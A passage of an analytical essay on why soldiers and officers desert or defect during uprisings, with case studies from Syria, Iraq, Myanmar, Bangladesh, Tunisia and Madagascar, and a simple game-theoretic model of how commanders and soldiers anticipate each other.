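To desert, a soldier needs time when nobody is watching him. *For Money or Liberty?* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) draws on accounts from about 90 former members of the Syrian forces. Home leave gave soldiers a chance to desert, so the army restricted it, and some officers then sold it. One special forces conscript bribed an officer for five days with his family and deserted during that time. A special forces officer paid his commander to extend his medical leave and used the time to plan his escape. Such bribes gave commanders a good reason to stay in the army, even though selling leave helped their men desert.

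The soldier also needs somewhere to go. Another Syrian deserter paid 50,000 pounds for a posting to Hama instead of Daraa, because a cousin in the rebel Free Syrian Army had told him to come there. The army normally kept soldiers away from their home towns to deny them this kind of help. A refuge can also come closer as the front line moves. More than fifty soldiers deserted in a fortnight from bases in Sittwe, a city in western Myanmar, according to Burma News International's *Over 50 soldiers desert army bases in Sittwe within 15 days*. Local military sources said that departures had risen after the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, captured two outposts near the regional headquarters. Those captures gave soldiers a shorter distance to run, though they may also have frightened them more.

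A soldier may stay because the ruler might punish his relatives or because they disapprove of his leaving. A Sunni general who left the Syrian army told Ohl and colleagues that the regime had arrested and tortured his son. A conscript who did not return from home leave said that his mother and brothers had asked him to go back to the army. Many interviewees had also worried that they could not support their families if they left, including 82 per cent of volunteers and half of the conscripts.

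### Why most leave alone

A soldier who wants others to desert with him has to tell them, and any of them may report him. The Syrian regime encouraged such reports by offering pay rises and cash for information on potential deserters.

Suppose, for illustration, that each comrade who knows of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of informing, whatever the others do. The chance that the plan stays secret is then 95 per cent with one comrade, 46 per cent with fifteen, and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. Real soldiers improve their odds by approaching their most trusted friends, but anyone who wants a whole company to mutiny must eventually rely on people he trusts much less.

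One Syrian deserter told fifteen fellow soldiers, all of them Sunnis, that he was going to leave. One joined him, and the rest said that it was too dangerous or that they expected to be discharged soon. Ohl and colleagues found that such experiences were typical. A conscript with a few months left to serve can wait, so he is unlikely to join a mutiny even if he hates the war.

A deserter can also succeed alone, but a mutiny needs many soldiers to refuse orders at once. If ten soldiers refuse and the rest of the company hesitates, the officers can arrest or shoot the ten. Syrian soldiers had reason to expect this, because by April 2011 the regime was already executing men who shirked orders to act against demonstrators.

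Officers who want to leave in a group face the same danger. In October 2021, eight months after Myanmar's army seized power, a magazine reported that the army had removed Brigadier General Phyo Thant, a regional commander, for planning to join an ethnic armed group with some of his officers. He had supposedly delayed so he could recruit more people. Selth (2021), in *Could defections threaten the survival of Myanmar's military regime?*, doubted the story, partly because intelligence services watch every senior officer and a plan involving so many people would probably leak. If the report was true, the plan leaked, so either way the case supports his point about secrecy.

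### Syria, 2011–12

In the spring of 2011 the Syrian army kept desertion down because several overlapping security and intelligence services watched the troops and punished disloyalty. Senior officers did not risk breaking with President Assad while the outcome was uncertain. From that summer, soldiers and low- and mid-ranking officers began to desert, and some of them helped to organise local militias against the repression. In 2012 the lower ranks deserted in large numbers. The senior commanders remained loyal but were losing control of their men.

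Senior Syrian officers left later and in far smaller numbers. Between June 2011 and March 2013, at least 70 high-ranking officers of the army and security services announced that they had defected, mostly on social media. About half were colonels, and many held staff posts in branches such as logistics, so they had no combat troops to bring with them. Several of the best-known defectors left in 2012, including a former commander in the Central Military Region, a pilot who flew his fighter to Jordan, and the first Syrian in space.

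Ohl and colleagues count a senior officer's departure as a defection even if he did not join the opposition, because they assume he had been committed to the regime. Syrians used one word, *inshiqaq*, for nearly every kind of departure. One former conscript said the word did not apply to him because he had only left the army.

Money explained much of the difference between the ranks, because ordinary soldiers had much less to lose by defecting than officers did. One colonel said he would lose a good salary, several cars and a farm. Commanders could also take bribes and sell army fuel, and some sold weapons to the rebels while keeping their posts. A member of one rebel group estimated that it got about 40 per cent of its arms and ammunition through deals with the regime's side. Officers who left often regretted it. A colonel who fled to Jordan received two salary payments from Saudi Arabia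 and then nothing. Another colonel thought that officers in Syria had seen how defectors lived abroad and decided to stay.

Religion only partly explains the soldiers' behaviour. Most deserters were Sunni Arabs, and Assad's Alawite minority was heavily overrepresented among officers, holding nearly 80 per cent of the officer posts in some elite units. Yet many Sunnis stayed, and Sunni soldiers rarely if ever acted together against Alawite officers. A lack of friendships does not explain why mutinies were so rare. Recalling March 2011, 74 per cent of the interviewees agreed that other members of their unit had been close personal friends, while almost 80 per cent said that they had not trusted their immediate superior. Ohl and colleagues put more weight on fear of informers, which grew as the regime described the uprising in sectarian terms and made Sunni soldiers warier of speaking in front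 of Alawites.

The interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, mainly in Jordan and Turkey, and most of the interviewees had left the army between late 2011 and early 2013. The sample leaves out soldiers whom the security services caught, those who gave up on leaving, and those who stayed by choice, so it probably understates how dangerous it was to plan with others. It also leaves out anyone who died fighting for the rebels. Volunteers seem to be overrepresented, since one comparison in the study covers 29 volunteers and 32 conscripts, and the army was made up largely of conscripts. Almost all the interviewees gave moral reasons for leaving, which former soldiers living among refugees have a strong incentive to do. The evidence for the contrast between ranks is stronger than the evidence for motives, because the contrast also appears in officers' public announcements.

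By one estimate, up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted by July 2014. The chain of command survived, although the army shrank from 295,000 people in the spring of 2011 to 120,000 three years later. These figures come from different sources and do not match exactly, because casualties also reduced the army and conscription added to it.

### Iraq, 1991

An uprising began in Iraq in March 1991, just after a US-led coalition had driven the country's army out of Kuwait in a chaotic retreat. At the uprising's height, the opposition held 14 of the country's 18 provinces. *Fight, Flee, or Foment*, a study based on fieldwork in Jordan, archives and Arabic military memoirs, examines why soldiers responded so differently. It cites an estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 of the army's million members defected, though "defected" seems to include many who only fled.

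The study finds that the causes differed by rank. Commanders consistently repressed the demonstrations. Their subordinates faced serious obstacles to leaving, but fled or joined the revolt when control over their units weakened and their own safety deteriorated. The defeat had created both conditions for thousands of men at once, so nobody had to recruit them one by one while informers watched. Around Basra, in the south, retreating soldiers reportedly led most of the fighting.

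Rank alone cannot explain who defected, because many Kurdish units in the north and a number of Shiite units in the south changed sides while most Sunni units stayed loyal. If whole units changed sides, either some commanders went with them, contrary to the general finding, or the soldiers left without their commanders. Ethnic or sectarian identity may have affected which soldiers wanted to break with Saddam Hussein, and the collapse of control may have determined which of them were able to.

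The revolt also failed quickly. By April the government had regained authority throughout the country with the help of the units that had held together. Hussein stayed in power despite losing perhaps a quarter of the army straight after a military disaster.

### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021, and the first police officers joined the protesters eight days later. Soldiers found it harder to defect because the public saw them as killers and they feared that nobody would take them in. New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar* traces how this changed. In March 2021 the Karen National Union, the country's oldest ethnic armed group, published a video of six captured soldiers and promised to treat them as part of the revolution. Soon afterwards two army captains, Nyi Thuta and Lin Htet Aung, announced from hiding that they had left the army, and they founded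 groups to help other soldiers leave. In August the opposition's National Unity Government (NUG) promised defectors and their families security and material support. From April 2022 it also paid rewards to defectors who brought equipment.

These groups partly solved the problem of informers, because a soldier could get advice and a route out from someone online without telling his fellow soldiers. According to Frontier Myanmar, Lin Htet Aung's group, People's Embrace, has helped about 2,500 soldiers leave, most of them in the first year after the coup.

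Most of the soldiers and police who left were of low rank. In October 2021 Selth described the soldiers as mainly young and unmarried, which fits reports that many others stayed because they feared for their families. About 100 of those who left were officers, none confirmed above the rank of major. Many of the police came from civil branches or were serving in their home districts, while apparently nobody had left the paramilitary police battalions. A police officer working in his own town knows the protesters and where he could hide, and he does not live inside a combat unit. By about 2024 the NUG had registered some 10,000 police as defectors but only 4,000 soldiers.

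People must denounce the dictatorship to register, but they do not have to fight it. The NUG's count therefore includes people who oppose the army but have not joined an armed force. It also leaves out a larger, unverified number of soldiers who deserted without registering.

More recent counts come from People's Goal, the group Nyi Thuta founded. Burma News International's *Over 2,500 POWs, Defectors, and Surrenders Recorded in 2025* gives the group's totals for 2025, and DVB's Burmese-language service reported the group's latest figures on 8 October 2026.

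| Period | Source | Defected | Surrendered | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to about 2024 | NUG registrations, in New Mandala | about 14,000, of whom 10,000 police | not included | not included |
| 2025 | People's Goal, in Burma News International | 1,039 | 157 | 1,382 |
| September 2026 | People's Goal, in DVB | 12 | 35 | 169 |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | People's Goal, in DVB | 4,037 in all three categories | | |

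Recorded defections fell from 174 in August 2025 to 39 that December and 12 in September 2026. The army has been retaking roads and towns, so soldiers may have fewer places to run to. But People's Goal compiles its figures from resistance groups' statements and the media, so the drop may also reflect less reporting by groups that are losing ground. DVB's *Surrenders in Bago and Sagaing regions* (2026) gives a larger NUG total of 20,000, but this combines soldiers killed with soldiers who defected, so it doesn't show how many defected.

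An officer of People's Goal said about 80 per cent of the people it recorded in 2025 were new recruits, many of them conscripted. Early defectors had mostly refused to take part in violence against civilians, but New Mandala reports that later ones seemed more tired of combat and afraid of dying.

No regular Myanmar army battalion is known to have defected as a whole under its commander and fought for the opposition. The nearest case is the Karenni National People's Liberation Front, an army-aligned militia that changed sides in Kayah State in 2023. This was the first large collective defection of the war, but a militia with its own leaders and local roots can be persuaded to defect more easily than an army battalion. MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Military News Updates* (2025) relayed an October 2025 NUG announcement that a battalion commander was among 68 people who had defected in September. Even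 if the other 67 were all his men, they would be only a fraction of a full-strength battalion.

Entire battalions have surrendered, however. Burma News International's *Over 6,000 Junta Troops Surrender Since Operation 1027* counted 6,065 troops, including officers, who surrendered after several ethnic armed groups began a joint offensive in October 2023. About 4,000 of them were in northern Shan State, where the offensive began. A commander who surrenders has usually lost the battle already, and his men go into custody instead of joining his opponents. These surrenders show that officers could still bring whole units with them, but not that the officers had turned against the junta.

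### What sergeants supply

Soldiers sometimes turn on their officers together, as the training company of the Volhynia (or Volynsky) Regiment did in Petrograd in February 1917. The role of Sergeant Kirpichnikov and the other squad and platoon leaders in that mutiny suggests why isolated soldiers rarely manage to do the same.

A sergeant lives with his men and has a good idea of who would join a mutiny and who would report it. He can call a few of them together without arousing suspicion because talking to soldiers is part of his work. The squad and platoon leaders who helped plan the Volhynia mutiny could each vouch for their own men, so nobody had to sound out every soldier in the company.

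Soldiers are also used to forming up on a sergeant's order, so Kirpichnikov could bring the morning parade forward by an hour. A private who tried this would have had to explain himself to every man he woke. The plot had to stay secret for only one night. When the commander arrived, the agreed cheer let each man hear that the others had not backed out, before any of them had to do anything more dangerous.

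Once the officers have gone, someone has to keep the men together, hand out ammunition and decide where to go next, and sergeants already do much of this every day. They can also approach sergeants in neighbouring units, as the Volhynia company did when it sent delegates to other barracks. Soldiers who desert alone have no such leaders and may never meet again.

The same closeness to the soldiers makes a loyal sergeant the commander's best means of detecting a mutiny, so the risk of mutiny depends heavily on what sergeants stand to lose. In Syria, sergeants were volunteers, unlike most of the soldiers under them, and volunteers were much more likely to worry about losing their income. That may be one reason so few Syrian units had a sergeant who led a mutiny, as Kirpichnikov did, although the interviews do not separate sergeants from other volunteers.

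Small groups of soldiers can still desert together, sometimes with a sergeant among them. In June 2026 four soldiers of Myanmar's Infantry Battalion 101, including a sergeant and a corporal, left their post in a village in Chin State and took their weapons and ammunition to a local resistance force, according to Chinland Guardian's *Four SSPC military soldiers defect to CDF-CDM Siyin with weapons* (2026). A few soldiers may make up most of the guard at a village post, which leaves them fewer comrades to fear. People's Goal said in September 2025 that former junta soldiers were increasingly leading group defections, MoeMaKa reported.

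### What departures from below achieve

Desertion takes soldiers away from the ruler and gives some of them to his opponents. Roughly half of the Syrians whom Ohl and colleagues interviewed had left to fight for the opposition, and the other half had left the country. Some deserters joined rebel groups mainly because they had no other way to live. The groups provided food and sometimes pay, about $50 a month in one Free Syrian Army unit. The best-funded groups were often jihadist, so a soldier who had deserted because he did not want to kill could end up in a harsher force than the one he had escaped.

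In Myanmar, far fewer deserters have taken up arms again. Frontier Myanmar reported an NUG estimate that 500 defectors had joined the armed resistance, out of some 10,000 deserters. One resistance leader told the magazine that his group rarely asked them to go to the front and mostly used them to check for landmines. Others have trained civilian recruits to handle weapons and explosives, which may help an inexperienced force more than a few extra riflemen would.

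A ruler can replace lost soldiers if his commanders and his administration keep working. Myanmar's junta conscripted more than 60,000 people in 2025, according to a research group of former soldiers cited by DMG (2026), nearly sixty times the number of defectors that People's Goal recorded that year. Conscripts are poor replacements because they are also the most likely to desert, but the army only needs most of them to stay for a while. It keeps them by force and by keeping them uninformed. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations described troops cut off in their positions and unable to learn that the army was losing, and brutal treatment for anyone caught escaping. The article urged governments to prepare for the army's collapse.

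The army did not collapse, and by July 2026, ACLED reported, it was recapturing strategic roads and towns while resistance groups were giving up large offensives for guerrilla warfare. Some resistance fighters were surrendering too, although the opposition dismissed the regime's largest claim, of about 500 people in March, as propaganda. In 2021 a senior NUG figure had said that 3 per cent of the army had already left and that losing another 0.4 per cent would set off its collapse. Selth saw no grounds for this and thought that only the loss of high-ranking officers and major combat units would threaten the junta. Desertions and surrenders have since gone well past 3.4 per cent without bringing the army down, which so far supports his view.

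Assad coped with having fewer soldiers by relying more on shelling and air strikes, which need fewer willing infantrymen, and by bringing in militias and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Desertion had helped turn the uprising into a civil war that he was too weak to win but, for years, strong enough to survive. His government fell only in December 2024, when a rebel offensive reached Damascus in less than two weeks and many of his remaining soldiers abandoned their posts.

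## How commanders and soldiers act on what they expect of each other

Commanders and soldiers each decide partly by guessing what the other will do. Suppose a ruler tells a general to clear a square by force. The general thinks half his men would refuse to fire, so he tells the ruler that the army will not attack civilians, and his troops stay in their barracks. He would have given the order if he had trusted his men to carry it out, but a historian who studies the episode will find that the general made the decision and his soldiers obeyed.

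This is anticipated refusal, the main difficulty for any claim that officers decide whether an army defects. The soldiers in the example decided the outcome in the most demanding sense, because the general would have chosen differently if they had been more willing to shoot. But they did not mutiny or desert, and may not even have complained, so researchers have almost nothing to count.

Generals also have reasons to claim falsely that they expect their soldiers to refuse orders. Telling a ruler "my men won't do it" is safer than telling him "I won't do it". After the ruler has fallen, a general can tell the ruler's supporters that he had no choice and tell the protesters that he followed his conscience. His own explanation is therefore weak evidence, whichever reason he gives.

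Soldiers also try to guess what their commanders will do. A soldier who expects his commander to change sides soon has a good reason not to shoot today, because the next government may put him on trial and the officer who gave the order may no longer protect him. In Yemen in 2011, a soldier who heard that other brigades were joining the uprising could reasonably have wondered whether his own commander would join too. If he had then refused to fire, it would have looked like a rank-and-file decision, although it depended on what he expected his commander to do.

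### A game in two stages

Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring*, described an army's response to an uprising as a two-stage game with six possible outcomes. The military leaders move first. They can retain the regime, replace it with another that suits them, or remove it altogether. Everyone below them then responds. If the leaders retain the regime, the soldiers defect at a high or a low rate, and if the leaders replace or remove it, the soldiers accept or reject the change.

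Silverman gives no payoffs for these outcomes, so the numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better for the people who get them. The last two columns describe two armies that differ only in how closely the regime watches its soldiers.

| Leaders | Soldiers | Leaders get | Soldiers get if closely watched | Soldiers get if loosely watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | Few defect | 10 | 2 | 2 |
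| Retain | Many defect | −20 | −5 | 5 |
| Replace | Accept | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace | Reject | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove | Accept | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove | Reject | −15 | 0 | 0 |

The solution to the game works backwards from the soldiers' choice. Closely watched soldiers who are ordered to repress get a payoff of 2 if they stay and −5 if they defect, so few defect. They would also accept a new regime. Their leaders can therefore expect a payoff of 10 from retaining the ruler, 6 from replacing him and 3 from removing him, so they retain him.

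Loosely watched soldiers get 5 by defecting, so many would leave if their leaders ordered them to repress. The leaders therefore expect −20 from keeping the ruler, so they replace him, and the soldiers accept. The leaders want the same things in both armies, and soldiers don't disobey in large numbers in either. The leaders act differently only because the soldiers would have responded differently to an order to repress.

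Real generals are rarely this sure about their men. Let *q* be the leaders' estimate of the chance that an order to repress would cause mass defection. Retaining the ruler is then worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*, or 10 − 30*q*. This is more than the 6 they would get from replacing him only if *q* is below about 13 per cent. Leaders who put the risk at 20 per cent would turn on the ruler, even though they think their soldiers would probably obey. Their estimate may also be wrong. Because generals act on what they believe about the soldiers, a false rumour of a mutiny can have the same effect as a real one.

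In Silverman's model, soldiers know what their leaders have chosen, but real soldiers often have to act before they find out. Suppose shooting is worth 2 to a soldier if his commander stays loyal and −10 if the commander changes sides the next day. Refusing is worth −6 if the commander stays loyal and punishes him, and 4 if the commander changes sides. Refusing is the better choice if the soldier thinks the commander is more than about 36 per cent likely to change sides.

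Commanders' and soldiers' expectations of each other can be mutually reinforcing. A general who learns that his soldiers expect him to change sides should trust them less, and that distrust may lead him to change sides. The same army might stay loyal if everyone in it expects loyalty and defect if everyone expects defection. Formal models of coordination are meant to describe this pattern.

Silverman's comparison of Libya and Syria in 2011 suggests that the soldiers' response depends mainly on surveillance. The leaders of both armies mostly stood by the ruler. According to rebel commanders, Libya's army of 50,000 had lost 6,000 soldiers about a week after the protests began, while Syria's army of 300,000 had lost only 10,000 to 15,000 after about seven months. Rebel commanders in both countries had reason to exaggerate, but exaggeration doesn't easily explain so large a gap. Silverman attributes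 it mainly to the security men in Syrian units, who could execute anyone they suspected of planning to defect. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, purged his officers and made senior ones communicate by letter, but he did not effectively monitor soldiers in ordinary units.

Libya's military leaders may have ordered repression because they misjudged how likely their soldiers were to leave. But they may also have ordered it expecting defections, since Gaddafi's sons led the elite units and could hardly have expected a good life under his opponents. If the leaders' payoff from replacing or removing the ruler is −25, they will retain him even when they are certain of mass defection. Open refusal by large numbers of soldiers should therefore be most common in armies whose leaders have too much to lose by changing sides.

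Silverman's game has no separate player for the officers between the generals and the soldiers. He warns against treating an army as a single actor, but he divides it only into the leadership and everyone else. In Bangladesh, Tunisia and Madagascar, majors and colonels did much to start the defections.

### Bangladesh, 2024

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh began protesting against a quota for government jobs. By early August they were demanding the resignation of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The United Nations human rights office's report on the repression, *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), draws on more than 260 interviews. It estimates that as many as 1,400 people could have died, most of them shot with the kinds of rifles and shotguns the security forces used.

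Police and paramilitary forces did most of the shooting. The government sent 27,000 soldiers onto the streets from 20 July, and OHCHR documented three occasions when soldiers deliberately fired lethal ammunition at protesters. On the first day, in the Mohammadpur area of the capital, Dhaka, soldiers fired several volleys into a crowd on the orders of their commanding officer and a civilian who seemed to be a magistrate.

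Serving officers told OHCHR that many junior and mid-level officers had been reluctant from the start to use force. One mid-level commander passed on an order to use force but told his subordinates to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold their fire.

The army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, took up his post on 23 June. He scheduled his first address to the officers for 3 August, Channel i Online reported, and they could attend at army headquarters or watch online. The Week's *Bangladesh Army chief Waker-Uz-Zaman faced junior officers' ire in meet* (2024) gives an insider's account of the meeting, which it dates to 2 August. Waker began by defending the deployment, saying the army had "performed well" and had fired 1,719 live rounds.

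Major Md Ali Haider Bhuyan then questioned whether the army's actions were legitimate and recited two verses from the Quran, asking for help against oppression and not to be complicit in it. Waker replied "Ameen". Major Hajera Jahan talked about the pain of losing children and the need for justice, and Waker agreed with her. Lieutenant Colonel Mahbub, who commanded an air defence regiment, suggested withdrawing the troops because the army was losing public support. Participants told OHCHR that several officers had said they did not want to shoot at their compatriots. The Week's *Revealed* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Prothom Alo, adds the practical objection that the guns on the army's armoured vehicles were so powerful that one bullet could kill five to seven people.

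According to a source quoted by Seli (2024) in *B'desh back on boil; Army says no firing*, Waker ended by saying that the army would stop firing. Her article appeared on 4 August, the day before Hasina fell, so neither she nor her source could have adjusted the story to fit the outcome. The public account, in Prothom Alo's *Army to support the nation in any situation* (2024), was blander, reporting that Waker had promised to stand by the people and had answered several questions.

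The Week's 2024 article says that the officers' anger compelled Waker to accept a demand for Hasina's removal, but none of the remarks it reports contains such a demand. There is much better evidence that, before Waker declined to enforce the curfew with gunfire, officers including at least one unit commander had told him they opposed shooting protesters or wanted the troops withdrawn.

The protesters planned to march on central Dhaka on 5 August, and the sources disagree about what Waker did the night before. Senior officials told OHCHR that at a late meeting he and other security chiefs assured Hasina they could hold the city, and agreed that soldiers and border guards would block the roads, by force if necessary. But in Reuters' *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (2024), two serving officers said Waker and his generals decided that night not to fire on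 civilians to enforce the curfew. An Indian official said Waker then told Hasina's office that his soldiers would be unable to impose the lockdown. Both accounts could be true if he made a promise in front of the police chiefs and ministers and then withdrew it in private. He may also have said his soldiers would be unable to impose the lockdown because he wanted Hasina's office to believe it, whether or not it was true.

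On the morning of 5 August the soldiers and border guards mostly let the marchers pass. One senior official testified to OHCHR that the army had not deployed the forces it had promised. Late that morning Waker told Hasina that the army could not keep the crowd from her residence, and at about two o'clock she left by helicopter.

The junior officers had objected first, but it was Waker who could bring the whole army with him. Once he had said there would be no more firing, soldiers who stood aside were doing what he wanted, so we cannot tell from their restraint on 5 August whether they would have disobeyed an order to shoot. The meeting may also have made each officer more confident that others shared his doubts, since hundreds of them could hear the same objections and the same reply. People outside the army noticed the meeting too. Fazle Elahi Akbar, who visited Waker's residence shortly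 before Hasina's fall, told Prothom Alo that it was one reason he expected something major within a day.

There are good reasons to doubt that many soldiers would have refused to shoot, even if they were reluctant to. At about half past eleven on 5 August, soldiers near Jamuna Future Park, a shopping centre in Dhaka, shot at a crowd that posed no apparent threat. OHCHR also heard that some units in the capital had commanders strongly loyal to Hasina's party and might have taken a harder line. Police near Savar, outside Dhaka, shot at the marchers even though officers there told a journalist that their superiors had forced them to deploy and that ordinary police did not want more casualties. Close to 400 people died across the country that day.

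Expectations may explain some of the difference between the police and the army. A police commander told OHCHR that the army had known since early that day that Hasina had fallen, while the police were "still defending the Government". If he was right, the police were still taking risks for Hasina after the army had given up on her.

Waker's choice almost certainly affected the outcome, because the march would have been far more dangerous if the army had carried out the plan. The officers' objections probably affected it too. Hasina had appointed Waker, and he had married into her family, so he had personal reasons to support her, and Prothom Alo's *July Mass Uprising 2nd anniversary* reports that her grip on power began to weaken after the meeting. But he could also see the size of the crowds, and officers had another reason to hold back because the United Nations had warned that soldiers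 involved in abuses could lose their places on peacekeeping missions. Everyone known to have confronted Waker was an officer, so Bangladesh is good evidence that a general depends on his majors and colonels, but only indirect evidence about the soldiers under them.

### Tunisia, 2011

Silverman wrote that Tunisia's President Ben Ali called on the army to open fire and that its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused. Several scholars have since argued that the army never defected and that the defections came from the police and the National Guard.

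Wolf (2024), in *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse*, supports this view with court statements, recorded calls and 99 interviews. Soldiers had in fact killed some protesters. Eleven days after Ben Ali's fall, Ammar told a court that he had supported Ben Ali throughout the protests and had waited for further instructions. His statement is more credible because it was unpopular at the time. On the evening of 14 January, Ben Ali telephoned Ammar from his plane and asked when he should come back, which he would be unlikely to ask a general who had just betrayed him.

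The mutiny that day began with Colonel Major Samir Tarhouni, who led the police's Antiterrorism Brigade. Members of the Trabelsi family, the president's widely hated in-laws, had been waiting at the airport since about noon, and pictures of them were spreading online. At around half past four, Tarhouni's wife, who worked at the airport, told him that the presidential plane was about to leave with Ben Ali on board. Tarhouni concluded that the regime was collapsing and took a few of his men to the airport to arrest the Trabelsis.

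Wolf argues that Tarhouni was wrong to think the president was fleeing, and that Ben Ali had come only to see off his wife and children. But news of the mutiny alarmed the head of presidential security, who persuaded Ben Ali to fly with them to Saudi Arabia. By acting on his mistaken belief, Tarhouni had helped bring about the escape he thought was already under way. The plane took off at 5.47 p.m. Crowds celebrated, and within an hour the prime minister announced that he was taking over as interim president.

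In *Fear, Violence, and Restraint*, Gallopin (2018) also argues that expectations drove the mutiny more than officers' interests or preferences did. In his account, the critical moment came when reserve forces faced the prospect of killing civilians on a large scale. Each officer then wanted to know what the others would do, because anyone who stood alone risked punishment and a split might lead to fighting between units. Gallopin argues that a few officers can sway a whole institution at such a moment.

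The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) describes research that drew on a leaked 1,200-page judicial file. According to the article, the leader of one elite force sent messages to the heads of similar units, some emphatic, some cryptic and some misleading. The other commanders then fell into line one after another, leaving the president without protection.

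The timing supports the emphasis on expectations. Everyone knew where the Trabelsis were, so Tarhouni could have gone after them at any point that afternoon, but according to Wolf he moved only after his wife's call. His estimate of whether the regime would survive had changed at half past four, while his anger at the family had not suddenly grown. Grievances still help to explain how he responded to the news, since an officer without them might have helped the family onto the plane. Tarhouni testified that it had upset him to see the president's relatives getting away while the police and soldiers prepared to fire on unarmed crowds.

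Wolf and Gallopin disagree about how many others Tarhouni brought with him. Wolf says Tarhouni's action did not set off a cascade. The defence minister, Ammar and the head of presidential security all tried to stop him, and the head of another police force did not believe his story at first. Gallopin describes a series of commanders who followed one another. They may be describing different groups. Units from the police and the National Guard took part, which fits a small cascade among elite forces, but there is no sign that the army joined it. Accounts also differ on whether Ammar tried to suppress the mutiny or ignored an order to do so. If he ignored the order, he was less loyal than his court statement suggests, and he may have doubted that his soldiers would fight the police.

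Tarhouni's choice was probably decisive, but only because of how Ben Ali reacted to it. Wolf thinks the regime could have survived, at least for a while, if the president had stayed. Her claim that he meant to return relies partly on Ben Ali and his relatives, who had a strong motive to deny that he fled. The account from Ben Ali's pilot is more persuasive, because the pilot says Ben Ali ordered the plane to be ready to fly back the next day. Ordinary soldiers and police had little visible part in these decisions. A commander started the mutiny, and he needed to convince other commanders.

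### Madagascar, 2025

On 11 October 2025, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit in Madagascar released a video urging the army, the gendarmes and the police to disobey their superiors and refuse orders to shoot protesters. Colonel Randrianirina, a leader of their unit, was making almost the same appeal in the days before he took power, so the call to disobey did not come only from the rank and file, as the video alone might suggest.

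The soldiers in the video were therefore asking others to take a greater risk than they were taking. They were defying the president and the high command, but a colonel from their own unit supported them.

Such a video can affect commanders even if no soldier acts on it. A colonel who knows that his men have watched it has to wonder how they would respond to an order to attack CAPSAT. His men may wonder whether he is about to join CAPSAT himself. Many people in Madagascar also remembered that CAPSAT had mutinied in 2009 and helped bring President Rajoelina to power, which gave them a reason to expect the unit to win again.

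It is unclear whether the soldiers or Colonel Randrianirina moved first. The video and his appeal came so close together that their order is little evidence of who led. Randrianirina had spent several months in prison from late 2023, accused of inciting a mutiny, so he probably did not need his soldiers to turn him against the president. But he needed them to believe that a mutiny could succeed, and they may have been ready before he asked. Settling the question would require knowing who proposed the video and whether he approved it beforehand.

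The senior generals could perhaps have changed the outcome by ordering other units to fight. Instead, the day after the video appeared, the armed forces minister accepted CAPSAT's choice of a new army chief. He and the generals may have agreed with the mutineers, wanted to avoid a battle between soldiers, or doubted that their own men would obey, and the public ceremony would have been the same in each case.

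### Refusals that never happen

Rulers and commanders send the units they trust and keep the others in barracks, so the soldiers most likely to refuse an order to shoot are the least likely to receive one.

Suppose 40 of an army's 100 battalions would refuse to fire on a crowd. The ruler needs 20 battalions and can identify 36 of the 40 unreliable ones. He leaves those 36 in barracks and picks 20 from the other 64, which include only four that would refuse. On average, about one of the 20 will disobey. A researcher who counted refusals would find a rate of about 6 per cent, even though 40 per cent of the army's battalions would refuse.

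The battalions left in barracks still limit what the ruler can do. If the protests grow until he needs 70 battalions, he must either use at least six that he does not trust or give way. The soldiers in those battalions would have influenced his decision without receiving any orders.

China's rulers made this kind of selection in 1989. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's article, the troops first sent to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square in Beijing became confused, shirked or disobeyed, and the army withdrew them. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, then signalled clearly that he would crush the protests, and the army brought in heavily indoctrinated troops from remote regions. The first operation shows that the leadership had good reason to be selective, and that the obedience of the second group of troops was not representative of the whole army.

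The division of labour in Bangladesh may similarly have hidden soldiers' willingness to refuse orders. A former senior official told OHCHR that the army's main role was to "boost the courage" of the police and other forces in front. Soldiers who stood behind the police had fewer occasions to refuse an order to shoot, so the scarcity of open mutinies there is weak evidence of what they would have done. It is also unclear whether the government gave the army this role because it doubted the soldiers. It may have regarded crowd control as police work.

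Refusals by deployed units can also overstate how unreliable the rest of the army was. Soldiers who face a crowd for days hear its appeals and may see people die, which can make them less willing to shoot than soldiers who stayed in barracks. Rulers may also keep their best units for their own protection, so the units on the street are not always the most loyal. To correct for these biases, a researcher needs to know which units the ruler did not deploy and why.

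### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be records of what commanders discussed before they decided. Accounts of the 3 August meeting show that Waker heard his officers' objections, but not how much weight he gave them. Minutes of his online meeting with the generals the next night might show this. If they spent it asking which brigades would obey, that would support the view that commanders acted because they expected soldiers to refuse orders. If they mostly discussed Hasina's prospects and their own positions, the soldiers would seem less important.

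Messages are useful as evidence because people write them before they know how events will end. At 12.55 a.m. on 5 August, the head of Hasina's bodyguard force sent two WhatsApp messages to the head of the border guard. The messages, which OHCHR obtained, appeared to contain the protesters' routes into Dhaka and their advice for getting around the security forces' lines. Some of the people closest to Hasina were evidently still preparing to stop the march. If Waker had already told her office that his soldiers couldn't enforce the curfew, they either hadn't heard or hadn't accepted it.

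The order of events can rule out some explanations. Seli's article shows that Waker promised not to fire before the final march, so his promise cannot have been a reaction to the crowds of 5 August. According to The Week's 2026 article, he had the political parties invited to army headquarters only on the morning of the 5th. A general who had long planned to remove Hasina would probably have approached them sooner, though he could have done so secretly. But the order of events cannot show that an earlier act caused a later one, and Waker might have reached the same decision even if every officer had kept quiet on 3 August.

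The most direct evidence of who decided would be an order that someone gave and someone else failed to pass on. If a general orders his troops to fire and the colonels keep the order to themselves, the colonels have refused. If the colonels pass it on and the platoons do nothing, the soldiers or their junior officers have refused. If the general never gives the order, we need to know what he had heard about his men. A researcher would need the orders at each level, with times, and the reports that came back up. OHCHR asked Bangladesh's army for written information and for meetings with its senior officers but received neither, so it could not establish what orders on lethal force the army had received or what its leaders had told the troops.

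## What cross-national data show about rank

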